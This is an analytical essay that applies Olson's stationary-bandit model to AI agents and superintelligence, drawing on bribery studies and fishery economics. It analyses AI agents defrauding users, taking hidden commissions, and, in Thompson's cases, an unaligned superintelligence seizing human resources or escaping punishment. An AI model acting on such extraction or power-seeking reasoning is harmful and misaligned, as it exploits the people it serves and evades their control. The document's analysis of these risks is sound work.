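# Olson's stationary bandit and AI agents: would extraction consolidate under one controller?

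## Olson's bandits and the question about AI agents

The stationary bandit theory explains how governments arise and why even selfish rulers leave their subjects something to live on. The American economist Mancur Olson set it out in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, a 1993 article in the *American Political Science Review*, and returned to it in *Power and Prosperity* (2000), a book published after his death. Olson contrasted the roving bandit, who strips a place bare and moves on, with the stationary bandit, who settles there, keeps all other thieves out, and takes only part of what people produce because the next harvest matters to him too. He thought that most kings were descended from stationary bandits.

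AI agents, meaning AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps and act on the world, can also take value from people. If many of them live off the same users or the same shared resource, would one agent, or whoever runs it, end up in control of the extraction, and would it then take less than the crowd had taken? Olson wrote about human rulers, and little published work applies his bandit model to populations of AI agents. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) cites him, and *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) takes up his earlier work on why groups fail to cooperate. Most conclusions about AI agents are therefore inferences from Olson's model, and nobody has tested them directly on such agents.

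Olson's bandits are unrelated to the "multi-armed bandit" of machine learning, a mathematical model of repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs. *Bandit Social Leaning Dynamics with Exploration Episodes* uses that model to study how people on online platforms learn from each other.

### Why large groups do not simply agree on order

Olson traced the idea to a remark he read as a student in a study of a poor village in southern Italy. A villager favoured monarchy because the king owns the country and, like the owner of a house, repairs the wiring when it goes wrong. Olson, a convinced democrat, disliked the conclusion, but he could not deny that an owner has a reason to keep his property in working order.

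Olson argues that theft takes people's goods and also their reason to produce more, so everyone could be better off under a peaceful order. Small groups do agree to keep the peace. A band of hunter-gatherers has perhaps 50 or 100 members in a handful of families, so each family gets a noticeable share of the benefit and can make plain that it will cooperate only as long as the others do. In a society of a million, someone who works to keep the peace bears the whole burden of that work but receives about a millionth of the benefit. Olson had developed this reasoning in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), and in 1993 he wrote that no one had ever found a large society that obtained order through an agreement among its individual members.

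The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources, disputed the more pessimistic half of this argument. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* recounts her objection that Olson's idealised cases do not match the cooperation researchers observe in the field, where people deal with each other repeatedly, talk, and favour those who return cooperation. The two disagree less than this suggests, because Olson's own account of small bands already relies on repeated dealings. He also allowed that small tribes could federate, though he thought the old problem would return once there were many tribes. They differ on how far cooperation can extend before it fails. That limit could well be different for software, which can exchange messages and keep records of past conduct far more easily than villagers can.

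### The warlord and the White Wolf

Most large societies have avoided anarchy, so if they do not reach order by agreement, it must come from somewhere else. Olson found his answer by chance, in a biography of the Chinese warlord Feng Yu-hsiang. In the 1920s men like Feng led armed bands, conquered territory, ruled it and taxed the population heavily for their own purposes. Feng was known for using his army against bandits, and Olson credited him with defeating the large force of a roving bandit called White Wolf. Most people in Feng's domain apparently much preferred him to the roving bandits. This puzzled Olson, because Feng had no more right to their money than White Wolf had, and he took it year after year, whereas a roving band soon left.

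The solution is that the two kinds of theft affect production differently. When any gang may arrive at any time and take whatever it finds, people have little reason to plant, build or save. Output collapses, and the gangs find little to steal. A bandit who seizes a territory and shuts the others out can replace plunder with a regular tax. His subjects then know they will keep the remainder, so they work and invest, and he collects a smaller share of a much larger output. How much smaller his share is depends on how strongly production responds to the tax.

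Olson says the stationary bandit has an encompassing interest, meaning a stake in a domain's total output large enough that he loses when output falls. Besides affecting how much he taxes, this interest leads him to protect his subjects, since each one is a source of revenue. He forbids killing and maiming and stops his subjects from robbing each other. He also spends his own money on police or flood levees when they raise output enough to repay him.

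*Power and Prosperity* has a more modern version of the story, in a passage that the blog post *What do you mean, "Metaphor"?* (2008) reprints at length. An ordinary thief in a big city takes all the money in the wallet because the harm he does to the city's prosperity falls almost entirely on other people. But a Mafia family that controls all crime in a neighbourhood loses income if robbery drives out shops and residents. Olson concluded that a family with a truly secure monopoly would commit no robberies and would sell protection instead, partly against other criminals and partly against itself. He took outbreaks of theft and violence in such a neighbourhood as a sign that the gang was losing control.

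For the same reason, Olson objected to writers who spoke of a "predatory state". He compared the stationary bandit to a rancher, who makes sure his cattle have protection and water, rather than to a wolf that preys on elk.

The rancher in the comparison keeps cattle for what he can get out of them, and Olson was explicit that the self-interest that makes a bandit settle also makes him extract the largest surplus he can. He thought the Bourbon kings of France and the Habsburg kings of Spain had collected all the revenue they could, and that the worst harm from autocracy came from the ruler's appetite for armies, prestige and more territory. Subjects of a stationary bandit do better than people under anarchy, but they may still do much worse than people under other kinds of government.

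Feng is a poor example of a stationary bandit. Yu, Chen and Lai (2017), in *The Demand and Supply of Protection*, call the example "ahistorical". Feng fought White Wolf in 1914, when he was an officer under the Peking government and several years before he became a warlord. He rarely stayed anywhere for long, and his troops were nicknamed the "Flying Army". In 1921, short of money to feed his men, he had them stop a train carrying government revenue and seize the cash, which is roving banditry. White Wolf, for his part, was not hated everywhere. The China Project's *White Wolf* quotes a folk song in which he "robs the rich, helps the poor".

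Olson's logic does not depend on Feng, but this does remove the only evidence he offered for what victims prefer. The same article may contain a better example for Olson. Yu and colleagues report that historians regard the economic effect of the warlords as negative on the whole, with a possible exception for a period of rapid industrialisation in Manchuria under Chang Tso-lin. They also name Chang as one of only two warlords who did not move around much. Yu and colleagues do not connect these facts, and one territory is weak evidence, but Olson would have expected growth under a settled ruler.

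### Two claims in one story

Olson's story combines two claims that need separate support. The moderation claim is that a sole extractor takes a smaller share than several extractors would take together. This is a comparison of two situations, not an account of how one becomes the other. The consolidation claim is a prediction that a struggle between rival extractors tends to end with one in control.

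The 1993 article covers the step between them in a single sentence, which says that the rationality of bandits "induces the bandit leader to seize a given domain". This explains why a leader would want a domain, but not how he could take it when every rival leader has the same motive. Olson's more careful statements are conditional. *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (1996), in which Olson and the economist Martin McGuire worked out the mathematics, begins with what happens "if" the leader of a gang can hold a territory. In the book, too, the bandit settles only if he is strong enough to keep the others out.

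Höijer (2004) bases a critique on this gap in *Theft by Bandits and Taxation by Kings*. He argues that competitive theft is an equilibrium in Olson's account, meaning that no one has a reason to change their behaviour unilaterally, so there is no reason to expect it to become a monopoly. He also finds the account circular, because a bandit who monopolises theft presumably already has a monopoly on violence, and that monopoly is then both the cause and the result of his rise. The first objection may be a little too strong, since a large enough prize gives a strong gang a reason to try for a monopoly, but it does show that the size of the prize is not enough to determine whether anyone wins it.

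The moderation claim can be true even if the consolidation claim is false. For example, two equally strong gangs might prey on the same town. Either gang would tax the shops lightly and keep the streets safe if it controlled the town alone, as Olson predicts, but neither can drive the other out. Whatever one gang leaves behind, the other will take, so both take all the money they find.

*The Market for Protection and the Origin of the State* (2005) models a setting in which people can organise their own security or get it from kings, kleptocrats or mafia dons who supply it for profit. The typical result is several competing lords, whose competition uses up everything that collective protection had saved. People can end up as badly off as they would be without a state, or worse. Olson also recognised that a balance of power can keep any one leader from winning.

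The Chinese record is mixed on consolidation. Yu and colleagues cite a count of more than 200 generals in the warlord years, from 1916 to 1930, so the wish to monopolise did not quickly produce a monopolist. The Communists eventually won the mainland in 1949. According to Yu and colleagues, they kept roving until they conquered it, and a government with no ability to rove can hardly expand. Their victory supports consolidation, but they achieved it by roving, quite unlike the bandit who prospers by staying put.

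Consolidation can also occur without restraint. One extractor may defeat all the rest and still take everything, for instance because it expects to lose control within the year.

### What AI agents could take, and from whom

Economists have begun to treat AI agents as participants in markets. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, describe them as autonomous software systems that perceive, reason and act in digital environments to achieve goals for human principals, the people or firms they work for. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, emphasize the ability to plan and carry out complex tasks over long periods with little direct human oversight. A model that answers one question and stops is not an agent in this sense, but it becomes one when someone gives it a budget, a goal and the means to buy, trade or run code.

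Extraction means taking value from people or a shared resource without giving equal value in return. Most of what such agents do is not extraction. For example, an agent that finds its owner a cheaper flight extracts nothing from the airline. The boundary can be hard to draw, and it is clearest in particular cases.

Some trading bots resemble Olson's roving bandits. On some digital exchanges, anyone can see an order before it goes through. A bot that spots a large purchase can buy first, let the customer's order push the price up, and then sell at the higher price. The customer pays more and gets nothing in return. By contrast, a bot that profits by bringing prices on two exchanges into line does other traders some service. Many of these bots follow fixed rules and are AI agents only in a loose sense, but the incentives are the same however the software works. If enough bots trade ahead of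 customers, customers will trade less or go elsewhere, and each bot bears only a small part of that loss.

Web crawlers, the programs that visit websites and copy their pages, use computing capacity that the site's owner pays for. A search engine's crawler usually gives something back, because search results send readers to the site. A crawler that gathers text to train an AI model, or to answer questions so that readers never need to visit, may give back little or nothing. Owners can respond by putting pages behind a login or publishing less, much as a farmer might leave a field unplanted if bandits were likely to take the crop.

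Agents can also manipulate or defraud people directly, for example by posing as a friend who needs money or by steering a customer towards a product that pays the agent's operator a commission. The shared resource here is trust. Every successful fraud makes people a little warier of all messages, including honest ones, and a swindler who moves on to the next victim has no reason to prevent this.

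In each case, many independent extractors look like roving bandits. Whether a stationary bandit could replace them depends on the domain, meaning the set of users or resources they extract from. Somebody might plausibly control a single exchange, but the whole web is much larger, and it is hard to see what would keep a new crawler out.

### Who the bandit would be

Feng commanded his own troops and spent the money himself. With AI agents, software may do the taking while a person directs it and a firm keeps the proceeds. The dominant controller is whichever party decides how much to take across the whole domain. It could be an AI agent acting for itself, a group of agents that have merged, a company or a state.

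Counting programs will not identify a dominant controller. A company that runs ten thousand trading bots and sets one limit on their combined take is a single controller. If it instead sells the same bot to ten thousand customers who each choose their own settings, there are ten thousand extractors, even though they run identical code. A bot that captures 60 percent of the profits on an exchange is still not a dominant controller if it has no power over who takes the other 40 percent, because others may take whatever it leaves.

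Writers on AI risk call an outcome unipolar if one AI system holds most of the power and multipolar if several do. Applied to AI agents, Olson's consolidation claim is a reason to expect something like a unipolar outcome within a domain, and his moderation claim is a reason to fear that outcome less. But Olson drew both claims from human bandits, who cannot copy themselves, merge into one mind, or be retrained by an outside developer to have different aims.

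## Why one extractor takes less than many

Simple arithmetic supports the moderation claim. Suppose the people in a domain produce 100 units when nobody takes anything from them, and less as extractors take a larger share. Let output be 100 × (1 − T), where T is the total share taken. People then produce 80 units if extractors take 20 percent, and nothing if extractors take everything, because they would keep none of what they produced.

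A sole extractor that takes the share T of this output receives 100 × T × (1 − T). Taking 40 percent leaves output at 60 and brings in 24 units. Taking 60 percent also brings in 24, because output falls to 40. The best choice is 50 percent, where output is 50, the extractor gets 25, and the producers keep the other 25. The remaining 50 units are never produced, but this is not a total loss, since people save the work of making them.

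The straight-line fall in output is only a convenient assumption. Azfar and McGuire (2001) make the same assumption in a worked example in *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy*, and their ruler also takes 50 percent. If people responded differently, the best share for a sole extractor might be a third or three quarters.

### Adding rivals

When a second extractor takes from the same output, each sets its own share, and people adjust their output to the two shares combined. An extractor that takes share a while its rival takes share b receives 100 × a × (1 − a − b) units. It does best by taking half of what the rival leaves, for the same reason that a sole extractor takes half of the whole. If the first extractor starts at 50 percent, the second takes 25. That leaves 75 percent, so the first cuts its share to 37.5. The second then raises its share to about 31, and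 the adjustments get smaller until each takes a third. Together they take 67 percent of an output of 33.3 units, or 22.2 units.

An extractor that takes half of what the others leave takes as much as it leaves for the producers. If all n extractors do this, output splits into n + 1 equal parts, one for each extractor and one for the producers together. The extractors therefore take n/(n + 1) of output in total.

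| Extractors | Total share taken | Output | Extractors' combined take | Left for producers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 67% | 33.3 | 22.2 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 83% | 16.7 | 13.9 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 91% | 9.1 | 8.3 | 0.8 |

A sole extractor ends up with more than several extractors would get combined, even though it takes a smaller share than they would together. Ten extractors get 8.3 units between them, a third of what one would get alone, so they would all gain if they could hold back together.

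Each extractor bears only part of the damage it does, so they do not hold back. Suppose two extractors take 25 percent each and split the 25 units a sole extractor would get. If one raises its share to 30 percent, output falls from 50 to 45, and that extractor gets 13.5 units instead of 12.5. The other still takes 25 percent, but its take drops from 12.5 to 11.25 because output is smaller. The producers lose 4.75. A sole extractor who made the same five-point increase, from 50 to 55 percent, would get both the gain of 1 and the loss of 1.25, leaving it 0.25 worse off.

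All this assumes that the extractors stay where they are, so even settled extractors will ruin a domain if there are enough of them. It also assumes that they choose once, at the same time and without an agreement. A cartel that held together could set the total at 50 percent, as a sole extractor would.

### Olson's reciprocal rule

Olson expressed the same idea as a rule that needs no formula for output. An extractor that receives the share s of a society's income should keep taking until the last unit it takes reduces that income by 1/s units. An autocrat who collects a third of all income stops when one more dollar of tax would shrink national income by three dollars, because his third of that loss cancels the dollar he gains. Olson estimated that a typical American lobby represents less than 1 percent of the country's earning capacity, so it has a reason to continue until the damage is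 at least a hundred times what it wins.

The rule fits the example with two extractors. Each takes a third of an output of 33.3 units. If one takes an extra percentage point, it collects about 0.33 units more at first. Output then falls by 1 unit, three times as much, and the extractor's third of this loss cancels the gain. A sole extractor, which takes half of output, stops when the last unit it takes reduces output by two. Each of ten extractors takes one eleventh and stops only when the last unit it takes reduces output by eleven. An extractor's share would be as small as the lobby's one hundredth only if the domain had 99 extractors, and people would then produce 1 unit of a possible 100.

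An extractor may also have a stake in output apart from what it takes. Olson's example is a majority that earns a third of national income in the market. If it taxed everyone at the autocrat's rate of one third, its last dollar of tax would cost it two dollars, one in lost revenue and one in lost earnings, so it would choose a lower rate. By the same reasoning, a company that runs an exchange and has a bot trading on it should set the bot to take less than an outsider would, because it loses fees when customers leave.

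The prediction about majorities has not held up well. In *An Olsonian puzzle*, Dourado compared 162 countries and found that the more democratic ones have larger public sectors. By his estimate, a completely autocratic government in a country of average wealth would spend about 24.5 percent of national output, and a completely democratic one about 37.5 percent. Tax burdens were also higher in more democratic countries. Some of the difference could be spending that voters want for themselves, and some autocrats may be unable to collect as much as they want. The results are a bigger problem for Olson's ranking of governments than for the moderation claim, which is not about kinds of ruler.

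### What a sole extractor pays for

McGuire and Olson's 1996 model also shows how much a sole extractor will spend on public goods, such as courts, roads and defence, for the people it taxes. Output, Y, falls with the tax rate, T, and rises with spending on public goods, G. The autocrat chooses T and G to maximize his surplus, T × Y − G. Each extra unit of public goods costs him 1 and returns only the share T of the output it adds, so he stops when the last unit adds 1/T units of output. At a tax rate of 50 percent, he stops when the last unit adds two units of output.

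A government that cared only about total output would keep spending on levees until the last unit spent added just one unit of output. The autocrat stops sooner, so he builds too few levees, but he builds the ones with the highest returns. Olson thought the gains from even a minimum of public order were often colossal.

Several extractors would spend much less on public goods than one would. If two extractors each take a third of output, each gains from spending another unit only if it adds more than three units of output. With ten extractors each taking an eleventh, it must add more than eleven. Each also benefits from what the others spend. In Azfar and McGuire's worked example, output rises with the square root of spending on public goods. Total spending on public goods would be about a fifth as much with two extractors as with one, and about a thousandth as much with ten. Output with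 two extractors would be about 30 percent of output with one, compared with 67 percent in the simpler example without public goods.

Azfar and McGuire asked whether a democratic local government could help people whom a selfish central ruler already taxes, by raising a little more tax and spending all of it on public goods. They found that it would choose to do nothing, because the ruler has already pushed the tax rate so high that residents would lose more from any additional tax than they would gain from the extra public goods. Money from elsewhere might not help either, because the ruler could cut his own spending and let the local government make up the difference. An AI agent that protects users and charges them for it could be in the same position if another agent is already extracting heavily from them.

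McGuire's *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance* (2015) later weakened the link between heavy taking and low spending. In its model, people also decide how much to work, and an autocrat may invest more in public goods than a benevolent government would, because his taxes shrink the economy so much that he invests to make up part of the loss. The model also assumes that the ruler spends nothing to stay in power, which is unlikely to be true of many bandits.

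For AI agents, the public goods would be whatever keeps users active. An agent that was the only extractor on an exchange might pay to keep hackers out, since a large theft would drive away the customers it extracts from. If fifty agents were extracting from the exchange, each would leave that expense to the others.

### Evidence from bribes

Corruption provides a fairly direct test, because sometimes one boss sets the bribes for all officials and sometimes each official sets their own. Shleifer and Vishny (1993), in *Corruption*, argued that corruption is very high under weak governments that do not control their own agencies. For example, someone may need permits from several offices to open a shop. A boss who collected all the bribes would keep the total low enough for the shop to open. If each office sets its own bribe, it ignores the money that the other offices lose when the owner gives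 up.

Shleifer and Vishny also argued that bribery distorts an economy much more than taxation does, because it is illegal and has to stay secret. If this is right, an AI agent that must hide what it takes could do more harm than Olson's bandit, who taxes openly, even if both take the same share.

Olken and Barron (2009), in *The Simple Economics of Extortion*, tested the idea on the roads of Aceh, an Indonesian province where a 30-year civil war had just ended. From November 2005 to July 2006, local surveyors rode with truck drivers on 304 trips to and from the province and recorded every illegal payment. Drivers usually travel with an assistant, so the surveyors did not stand out. They recorded more than 6,000 payments to police, soldiers and weigh-station attendants. Drivers spent about $40 a trip on bribes, extortion and protection, or 13 percent of the cost of the journey. A checkpoint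 payment was usually between $0.55 and $1.10, often made in cigarettes. Officers mentioned a specific violation in only 21 of the 5,387 checkpoint payments.

The trucks came from firms that agreed to take part, so they may not represent all traffic on these roads. But direct observation was probably much better than asking drivers. When Olken and Barron interviewed drivers who had just finished a trip, the drivers reported bribes that were on average more than double what the surveyors had seen.

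A truck has to pass every checkpoint, so all the officers collect bribes from the same trip. In Olken and Barron's model, n officers each set a price, and fewer trucks make the trip as the total price rises. If the number of trips falls linearly with the total price, this is the n-extractor example in another form. Under the usual assumption that demand becomes more sensitive as the price rises, more checkpoints mean a higher total. When some checkpoints close, the remaining officers charge more, but not enough to make up for the lost bribes, so drivers pay less overall. A central boss would keep the total at the level that suited him however many checkpoints he had, so closures would save drivers nothing.

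Under the peace agreement, the government withdrew more than 30,000 soldiers and police from Aceh, and on the road from Meulaboh the average number of checkpoints inside the province fell from 30.6 to 2.5. The road continues through North Sumatra, where the withdrawal did not apply and the number stayed at about 12. For every 10 percent fall in the number of checkpoints on the whole route, the average bribe officers charged in North Sumatra rose by roughly 5 to 8 percent.

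Olken and Barron estimate that an 80 percent cut in checkpoints, about the size of the fall on the two main routes after March 2005, reduced what drivers paid at checkpoints by 51 percent. If the remaining officers had not raised their prices, payments would have fallen by 80 percent. The 51 percent figure uses their smallest estimate of the price response, and their other estimates would all give a smaller saving.

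It is less clear whether each officer set his own price. In most versions of the main test, the results are also compatible with a central boss. Olken and Barron therefore compared districts within the same trip and found that crossing a district cost about 6 percent more for every 10 percent more checkpoints in it. This fits separate pricing better than a district commander who fixes the total, but the estimates became much less precise when Olken and Barron used troop numbers to isolate the effect of the withdrawal.

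The n-extractor example gets the direction of the effect right but greatly exaggerates its size. With 40 checkpoints, it predicts that officers would take 98 percent of everything and hardly any trucks would run. In reality, the trucks kept running, and illegal payments were a modest part of their costs. Olken and Barron suggest that officers may hold back because very high bribes could cause a political backlash that closes every checkpoint. They also found that officers had surprisingly little bargaining power, which they call a puzzle.

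They also found that officers charged more for newer trucks and for valuable cargo, which is less encouraging for the moderation claim. In the example, a sole extractor restrains itself because it sets one rate for everyone, and a high rate reduces output. An extractor that knows how much each victim can bear could set a separate rate for each and take more without losing as much output. An AI agent that can read a user's messages and past purchases may know this far better than a policeman looking at a truck.

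### Victims who can leave

The drivers in Aceh could not choose which officers to pay. Where victims do have a choice, rivalry between extractors can lower the take.

Suppose two extractors each have exclusive control of half the people, and nobody can move. Each takes 50 percent, the same share a single extractor would take from everybody. The second extractor does no harm here, because neither one's taking reduces the output of the other's people.

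Suppose people can move freely to whichever extractor takes less. At a 50 percent share, each extractor gets 12.5 units. If one cuts its share to 45 percent, everyone moves to it, output rises to 55, and it gets 24.75. Its rival must then take even less to win anyone back, and the undercutting continues until both take little more than the cost of the services they provide.

This is close to the economist Charles Tiebout's argument about local government in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956), in which residents choose between towns by comparing taxes and services. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* applies the same logic to superintelligent AI systems whose human subjects can flee to a rival.

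Olson acknowledged in a footnote that exit matters. He noted that the earliest states arose mainly on farmland surrounded by deserts, mountains or coasts, where defeated tribes had few places to flee to. People can also stay and send their wealth abroad. Olson observed that capital often leaves dictatorships for stable democracies, even though it earns modest returns there.

Most victims can leave, but they will stay as long as they would lose more by moving than they would save. An extractor can therefore take somewhat more than its rival without losing anyone. To choose the one that takes less, victims also need to know what each extractor takes before they commit. Someone who discovers a fraud will avoid the swindler afterwards, but has already lost the money.

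### Agents that share users and agents that compete for them

Both arrangements are likely among AI agents. Someone might buy a bicycle with the help of three agents from different companies. One searches for models, one compares reviews and one handles the payment, and each adds a hidden commission. The buyer reacts to the final price, so the agents are in much the same position as the officers on the Meulaboh road. In the straight-line example, the three agents would take 75 percent, while a single agent doing all three jobs would take 50 percent.

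Web crawlers also share their victims, since a website's owner reacts to the total traffic. Swindlers do too, because people can't choose which swindlers contact them and can avoid them only by ignoring all messages from strangers.

When general-purpose assistants compete for subscribers, however, a user who suspects that one is recommending products to earn a commission can cancel it and try another. A company that takes less from its users can therefore win customers from one that takes more.

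The two situations differ in what happens when one agent starts to take less. If the other agents gain because users now do more business, they are all taking from the same output. If the others lose users to that agent, they are competing. Some agents will do both, for example when rival assistants send their users to the same payment agent.

In the example, replacing two agents with one lowers the take from 67 to 50 percent if they share the same users, but raises it from almost nothing to 50 percent if they compete for users who can leave freely. Olson's argument is therefore a reason to welcome a single controller in the first case and to oppose one in the second.

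Competition also protects users only while they can realistically leave. An assistant that has years of a person's correspondence, preferences and passwords is hard to replace, and the company that runs it profits from keeping it that way. If every assistant works like this, each company could take as much from its own users as a monopolist would, even with a dozen rivals.

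## When a lone extractor still takes everything

The sole extractor in the straight-line example stops at 50 percent because a larger share would bring in less. This assumes the extractor is patient enough to care about what it will collect later, since people often cut back production only after they have been robbed. It also assumes dependence, meaning that the extractor has no better use for the people, or for the land and energy they live on, than to let them produce. An extractor that lacks either patience or dependence may take everything, even if it has no rivals.

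### Rulers with no future

Olson saw that a stationary bandit who cares only about getting through the next year gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax it will yield in that year. If a mill is worth 100 and yields 8 a year in tax, a ruler who expects to be gone within the year does better to seize it. A ruler who expects to stay for 20 years, and values later income as much as income today, should leave the mill with the miller, because he will collect 160 in tax. A ruler who expects to lose power soon also gains by refusing to repay his debts and by printing money, although printing money leads to inflation. A ruler with no reason to consider future output becomes a roving bandit.

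Olson points out that war can make a ruler unsure which territory he will hold. This shortens his time horizon for each piece of land, even if he is confident of ruling somewhere. Similarly, a company with trading bots on ten exchanges might plunder the one that is about to expel it and restrain itself on the other nine.

Output also depends on whether subjects expect to keep the return on what they invest, and nobody in an autocrat's domain can hold him to a promise not to confiscate it. Olson thought this gave subjects a sincere reason to say "long live the king". It also helps explain why so many societies accepted hereditary rule, although a king's son is almost never the most talented candidate. A king who cares about his heir's income has a longer horizon. But Olson wrote that history offers no example of a long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who respected their subjects' property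 and contracts. A patient extractor may therefore get less than the simple arithmetic suggests, because people fear that it will change or that a less patient one will follow.

### Thompson's four cases

The economist Henry Thompson applied this reasoning to AI in *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (revised June 2026). He considers an artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system far more capable than any human, that gives no weight to human welfare. Its goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, a standard example in writing on AI risk. For this it needs zinc, which people own and which it can buy or steal. Thompson examines four situations, and in each one people are in a weaker position than before.

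At first, people can still punish the ASI with fines, limits on electricity and computing power, or the loss of its internet access. The ASI would rather buy zinc than steal it and be punished, so a credible threat is enough to deter theft. But the threat is credible only if punishing the theft harms people less than tolerating it. If a theft does them 3 units of harm and punishing it would do 5, they will let it go, and the ASI will foresee this and steal. Thompson compares this to the crime that societies tolerate because perfect enforcement would be too expensive. An AI agent that took a few cents from each of a million users could go unpunished for the same reason, at least until a regulator acted for all of them.

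In the next case, the ASI is too strong to punish, but equally strong ASIs control neighbouring areas and people can move some of their production there. The ASI now has a reason to "skim", or take little enough that people stay. If it ever takes everything, they move that production for good, and in every later period the ASI gets only what they can't move. A sufficiently patient ASI therefore skims. The argument needs at least one rival that takes less, because people would gain nothing by moving if every ASI took everything. Thompson suggests that such a rival might need less zinc, be more benevolent or be better at stealing.

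People lose the ability to leave for a rival ASI if the ASIs collude or if one is far stronger than the others. This is Olson's case, and a patient ASI will tax people as a stationary bandit would. Thompson extends this even to slavery. A patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education if they raised the amount it could take over time, and would avoid torture that reduced output. This protects people only where treating them better increases what the owner can take.

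Finally, the ASI can take from people only once, so it has no encompassing interest in their future output. Thompson borrows from the economist Peter Leeson's model of banditry in west central Africa before colonial rule. People protect themselves by producing only what they need to live on, which leaves little to steal. An ASI that wants more zinc must then pay in advance and wait while people make it. Suppose the zinc is worth 50 to the ASI and ignoring people to do something else is worth 40. The ASI will pay if zinc after the wait is worth at least 80 percent as much to it as zinc today. So even a single trade requires some patience over one short delay.

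This last case is the least convincing of the four. It requires people to jointly limit their production, although each might like to build up savings. The model also leaves out the work they would avoid by keeping the advance payment and producing nothing. And it doesn't let the ASI threaten people until they produce more, as slave owners did.

### How much patience is enough

Thompson derives an exact condition for an ASI whose subjects cannot leave. Let S be what the extractor gets from a one-time grab, T the steady tax it could collect each period instead, and s the smaller amount it can take each period after a grab. The discount factor, δ, is how much one unit gained a period later is worth now, and lies between 0 and 1.

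Taxing forever is worth T + δT + δ²T and so on, which adds up to T/(1 − δ). A grab brings in S at once and s in every later period, for a total of S + δs/(1 − δ). Taxing is at least as good if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

The right side is what the extractor gives up today by taxing. The left side is the fall in its takings after a grab, discounted because it comes one period later.

Suppose S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10. Taxing brings the extractor 60 less than a grab today, but a grab reduces its later takings by 90. For taxing to be worth at least as much as a grab, the discount factor δ must therefore be at least 60/90, or about 0.67. When δ is 0.5, taxing is worth 80 and the grab 110, and when δ is 0.9, taxing is worth 400 and the grab 190.

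Thompson expects an ASI to pass this test easily because it has no natural lifespan and can be backed up, so most of its existence lies in the future. But a backup preserves the software, not its control over the domain. Suppose an extractor values income next year at 95 percent of income today but has a 30 percent chance of losing control before then. Its effective discount factor is 0.95 × 0.7, or 0.665, which is just below what the test requires. AI agents could lose control because of rivals, court orders or retraining by their developers, and the ability to live forever in principle doesn't reduce any of these risks.

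The length of a period, which in this model is the time people take to react, also matters. An agent that values money a year from now half as much as money today has a discount factor of 0.5 per year, but about 0.94 per month. Even an agent this impatient gains from restraint if its users would notice a grab and leave within a month, because it would soon lose their business. If they would take years to notice, the loss is too distant to deter it.

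A large enough seizure can outweigh this. The extractor can take people's savings and equipment as well as what they are currently producing. If it could seize 300 instead of 100, with the other numbers unchanged, it would need a discount factor of about 0.9 to hold back. An agent that can empty its customers' bank accounts therefore needs much more patience to hold back than one that can only take a cut of their trades.

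Thompson also assumes that output never recovers from a grab. If people recovered after one bad period, the extractor could take 100, then 10, then 100 again. This averages 55 per period, more than the 40 it would get from taxing, so even an extractor with unlimited patience would keep grabbing. People who remember the last grab would probably rebuild less readily, but a swindler who meets new users every month takes from people who have no such memory.

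### The fishery with one owner

Boats that share a fishery tend to overfish it for the same reason that rival bandits ruin a town. But in 1973 the mathematician Colin Clark showed that even a sole owner may find it profitable to catch every fish.

Under Clark's condition, as Cropper restates it in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources* (1988), extinction is usually more profitable than continuous fishing if the owner's discount rate is higher than the fastest rate at which the species can grow. The discount rate is roughly the annual return the owner could earn on other investments. For example, an owner whose whales multiply by 3 percent a year and whose bank pays 5 percent earns more by selling the whales and banking the money. Blue whales breed so slowly that Clark concluded it could be profitable to hunt them until there were too few left to be worth hunting. The high cost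 of finding the last few animals may save some of them.

The owner in this example may plan for centuries and still prefer the bank. An ASI could be in a similar position if machines were a very good investment. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, suggest that growth in a fully automated economy could rise towards the pace at which computing power accumulates, which has historically been 20 to 30 percent a year. An ASI that can reinvest at 25 percent has a discount factor of 1/1.25, or 0.8, however long it expects to live.

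That much patience is enough if a grab yields 100, but not if it yields 300. Invested at 25 percent, the 300 would bring in 75 a year. The ASI could still take 10 a year from the impoverished people, for a total of 85 a year, compared with 40 from taxing them instead. Thompson's argument from the long life of software counts the extra time the ASI would have to collect taxes but leaves out the extra time it would have to earn returns on whatever it seizes.

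Cropper adds a second route to extinction, which does not require a high discount rate. Some species have a minimum viable population, below which deaths exceed births. If the stock is only slightly above this minimum, it grows so slowly that the owner would wait a very long time for a good catch. The owner may then do better to take what is left, provided the catch remains profitable below the minimum.

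As a simplified example, suppose the minimum is 1,000 fish, and the number above the minimum grows by 10 percent a year until the stock reaches 2,000. From then on, the owner can catch 100 fish a year forever. At a discount rate of 4 percent, those catches are worth 2,500 fish today, so an owner who starts with 2,000 fish should preserve them. But if the owner starts with 1,010, the surplus takes about 48 years to grow from 10 to 1,000. With that delay, the same catches are worth fewer than 400 fish today, and the owner gains more by selling all 1,010 now.

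Cropper notes that open fishing may be what reduced the stock to this level. A monopolist may therefore arrive too late to rescue a domain from roving bandits. An online exchange, for instance, needs enough customers for buyers to find sellers. If many competing bots have already driven most of them away, a company that gains control of the exchange might have to wait years for trade to recover. It could do better by taking what it can from the remaining customers and closing the exchange. If the company had taken over earlier, it would have had a reason to protect the exchange.

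### When people produce too little

All these calculations depend on people having something worth taking. Thompson concludes that full confiscation can happen only if punishment, exit and patience all fail together. He leaves dependence off this list because, as he explains in a footnote, he thinks human output would remain valuable to an ASI.

The reason is comparative advantage, the principle that you can gain by leaving a task to someone who is worse at it if your own time has a better use. Suppose an hour of the ASI's computing can either make 10 units of zinc or solve an engineering problem worth 1,000 units of zinc. People make zinc much more slowly, but if they supply the 10 units, the ASI can spend the hour on engineering. It therefore has a reason to keep people at work and tax what they make.

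The principle is sound, but it does not guarantee that human work is worth enough to live on. The ASI can add working hours by building more machines. If a new machine can do a person's yearly work at a cost of 2, that work saves the ASI only 2. A person who needs 6 a year to survive costs more than they save. Growiec and Prettner expect that once machines can substitute for people in all tasks, people will be employed only while they can compete on price, and that eventually they will not be able to. The Intelligence Curse, an online essay about the incentives that advanced AI would create, warns that people may not earn even subsistence wages.

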